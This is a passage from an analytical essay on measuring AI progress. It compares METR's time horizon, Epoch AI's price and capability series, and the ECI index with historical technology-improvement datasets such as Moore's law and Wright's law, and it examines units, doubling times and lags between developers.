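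Even with physical units, the growth rate depends on the choice of measure. Triulzi and Magee's series for medical scanners measures resolution per millimetre. Counting the points a scanner can distinguish in a cubic millimetre would cube the resolution term and so triple its contribution to the growth rate. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, use such powers to explain why technologies improve at different rates. In their model, ideas accumulate exponentially in every technology, but performance scales with a higher power of a design change in some technologies than in others. Interactions among components also slow improvement in some technologies. Part of the difference between two growth rates can therefore come from how performance depends on size or shape, even if new ideas arrive at the same rate.

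Finding a unit that keeps its meaning is harder still. Farmer and Lafond consider electricity a good case because a kilowatt-hour stays the same, although cleaner and safer generation costs more. They consider television sets a bad case because the sets improved so much. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that a modern transistor may perform very differently from an early one. Both groups accepted such flaws to get enough data. That is reasonable when comparing forecasting methods, but it is a weakness when ranking technologies by how fast they improve.

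### AI series that could join these datasets

The price of reaching a fixed test score most closely resembles the older cost series. However, Epoch AI's price series begins in March 2023, so it falls short of the ten years of data that Nagy and colleagues require. Companies also seldom publish how much of each service they produce. METR's time horizon would fit better with the performance datasets. Its record starts in 2019, and Triulzi and Magee accept some series with only five observations.

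Before such a series could join, an analyst would have to state several choices that change its level or its growth rate.

| AI series | Older counterpart | What an analyst would have to declare |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed score | Unit cost | Test, score, whether the price is per token or per completed test |
| Training compute for a fixed score | Input per unit | Test, score, which stages of training count |
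| Time horizon | Performance | Tasks, success rate, who supplied the human times, the agent's budget |
| Odds of beating a fixed opponent | Performance | Opponent, prompts, voters, rule for deciding a winner |

The agent's budget matters because performance measures for older technologies usually divide by a constraint, such as cost, and the time horizon does not. An agent that doubles its horizon by spending ten times as much per task completes fewer minutes of work per dollar. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, require a performance measure to include the factors that affect a buyer's decision, such as watts per dollar for solar panels. By that standard, time horizon data needs to be accompanied by data on cost per task over the same period.

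ECI could not be included in the comparison in its present form, because its points do not measure an amount of anything a buyer receives. Converting it to minutes would not help much, since METR already provides a series in minutes and the conversion adds a source of error.

### Moore's law and lists of doubling times

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is the usual standard for fast progress. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) include Moore's law on a chart of AI doubling times. They report that training compute for leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. They also report that the size of the smallest model able to solve a difficult technical challenge halved every three months, and that the difficulty of tasks models can complete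 doubled every seven months. From this last rate, they conclude that AI becomes over three times as capable each year and will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. They add that it is not yet known whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

The seven-month figure comes from METR's time horizon, so task length, measured in human minutes, triples each year. The other two figures measure inputs. Faster growth in training compute means that companies are using more computation, even if they are using it wastefully. A shrinking minimum model size means that a smaller model can achieve the same result. O'Neill and colleagues separate technical performance from research and investment, but their three-month and seven-month figures still describe different things, so the shorter one doesn't show that models are shrinking faster than they are improving.

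The same difficulty arises within a single technology. Chips improve at different rates on different measures, and none of these rates is the true speed of progress. According to the table of older technologies, the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 23 months, while the cost of a transistor halves every 17. If the chip's area stays the same, the width of a transistor halves only every 46 months.

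METR's horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the number of transistors on a chip every 23 months, so the horizon doubles about six times as often. To conclude that AI is progressing faster than chips, one must name something that both the horizon and the transistor count contribute to, such as usefulness. Suppose that usefulness grows as the horizon to the power p and as the transistor count to the power q. Usefulness then doubles every 3.6/p months for AI and every 23/q months for chips, so AI is progressing faster only if p is more than about 0.16 times q. Neither p nor q can be determined from either set of data. If usefulness instead rises with the logarithm of the horizon, it grows by the same amount each time the horizon doubles and has no constant doubling time to compare with that of chips.

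The two rates also include different amounts of extra spending. Tadepalli uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and additional compute for the rest. On that estimate, METR's horizon doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 would lengthen to about 285 days without the growth in compute.

Older technologies also benefited from growing industries. Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power of cumulative production, forecast costs slightly better than a steady yearly decline. The two performed almost equally well because production tended to grow exponentially. Under Wright's law, an industry that expands twice as fast cuts its costs twice as fast, even if each doubling of production lowers costs by the same percentage. A yearly rate of improvement therefore depends on both how much a technology improves with each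 doubling of production and how quickly production grows.

Faster improvement does not show which technology is ahead, even when both are measured in the same unit. Farmer and Lafond can compare solar power with coal because both produce electricity. After adjusting for inflation, the price of solar modules fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013, while the price of coal showed no long-term trend. Yet in 2013 Nagy and colleagues expected household solar electricity to cost about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, more than the roughly 5 cents that coal power cost when they wrote.

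The share of work that AI can do might serve as a common unit. Tadepalli converts the horizon into a share of AI research, assuming that an AI can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. He weights tasks by working hours and assumes that the share of work in tasks longer than t is proportional to t^(−k). Each doubling of the horizon then automates a fraction 1 − 2^(−k) of the remaining human work. His central value of k, 1.31, gives 60%, but his range of 0.52 to 1.87 gives 30% to 73%.

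Tadepalli estimates k from 96 METR tasks with measured human times. METR chose those tasks for testing, so their lengths may not match those of tasks in real research. The conversion gives the doubling of minutes a practical meaning, but that meaning depends mostly on the assumptions about work.

### Months behind and dates reached

Analysts can compare order and timing without a common unit, because relabelling the scores does not change when a model passed a threshold. They can therefore say how many months one model lags another on an Elo rating, an index or a time horizon, provided that both models take the same test under the same conditions.

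People often calculate the lag another way, by dividing the gap in scores by the yearly rate of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found the top ten models within about 0.2 units of each other. At 0.55 units a year, that is about 4.4 months, and the paper concludes that the leading developers are within a year of one another, probably only a few months apart. Unlike a comparison of observed dates, this calculation assumes that the scale has roughly equal intervals and that progress is steady. But it gives an estimate before the trailing developer has caught up, when dates alone show only that the lag is at least as long as the time since the leader passed the threshold.

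A test can still distort the measured lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones if it favours one group, even though relabelling its scores would leave the lag unchanged. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that open-weight models are more heavily optimized for benchmarks, so ECI may understate how far they trail. If this optimization added three points to an open-weight model's score, then at 14 points a year the measured lag would be about two and a half months too short. A new test that no developer had prepared for would give a better estimate.

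The capability gap between two developers can also widen while the lag in months stays constant. If the leader's time horizon doubles every seven months, a developer six months behind has a model with a little over half that horizon. If the doubling time falls to 3.6 months, the same lag leaves the developer with less than a third of the leader's horizon. Estimating when a capability will become widely available requires the lag in months, but a customer choosing between today's models needs to know which tasks each can complete.
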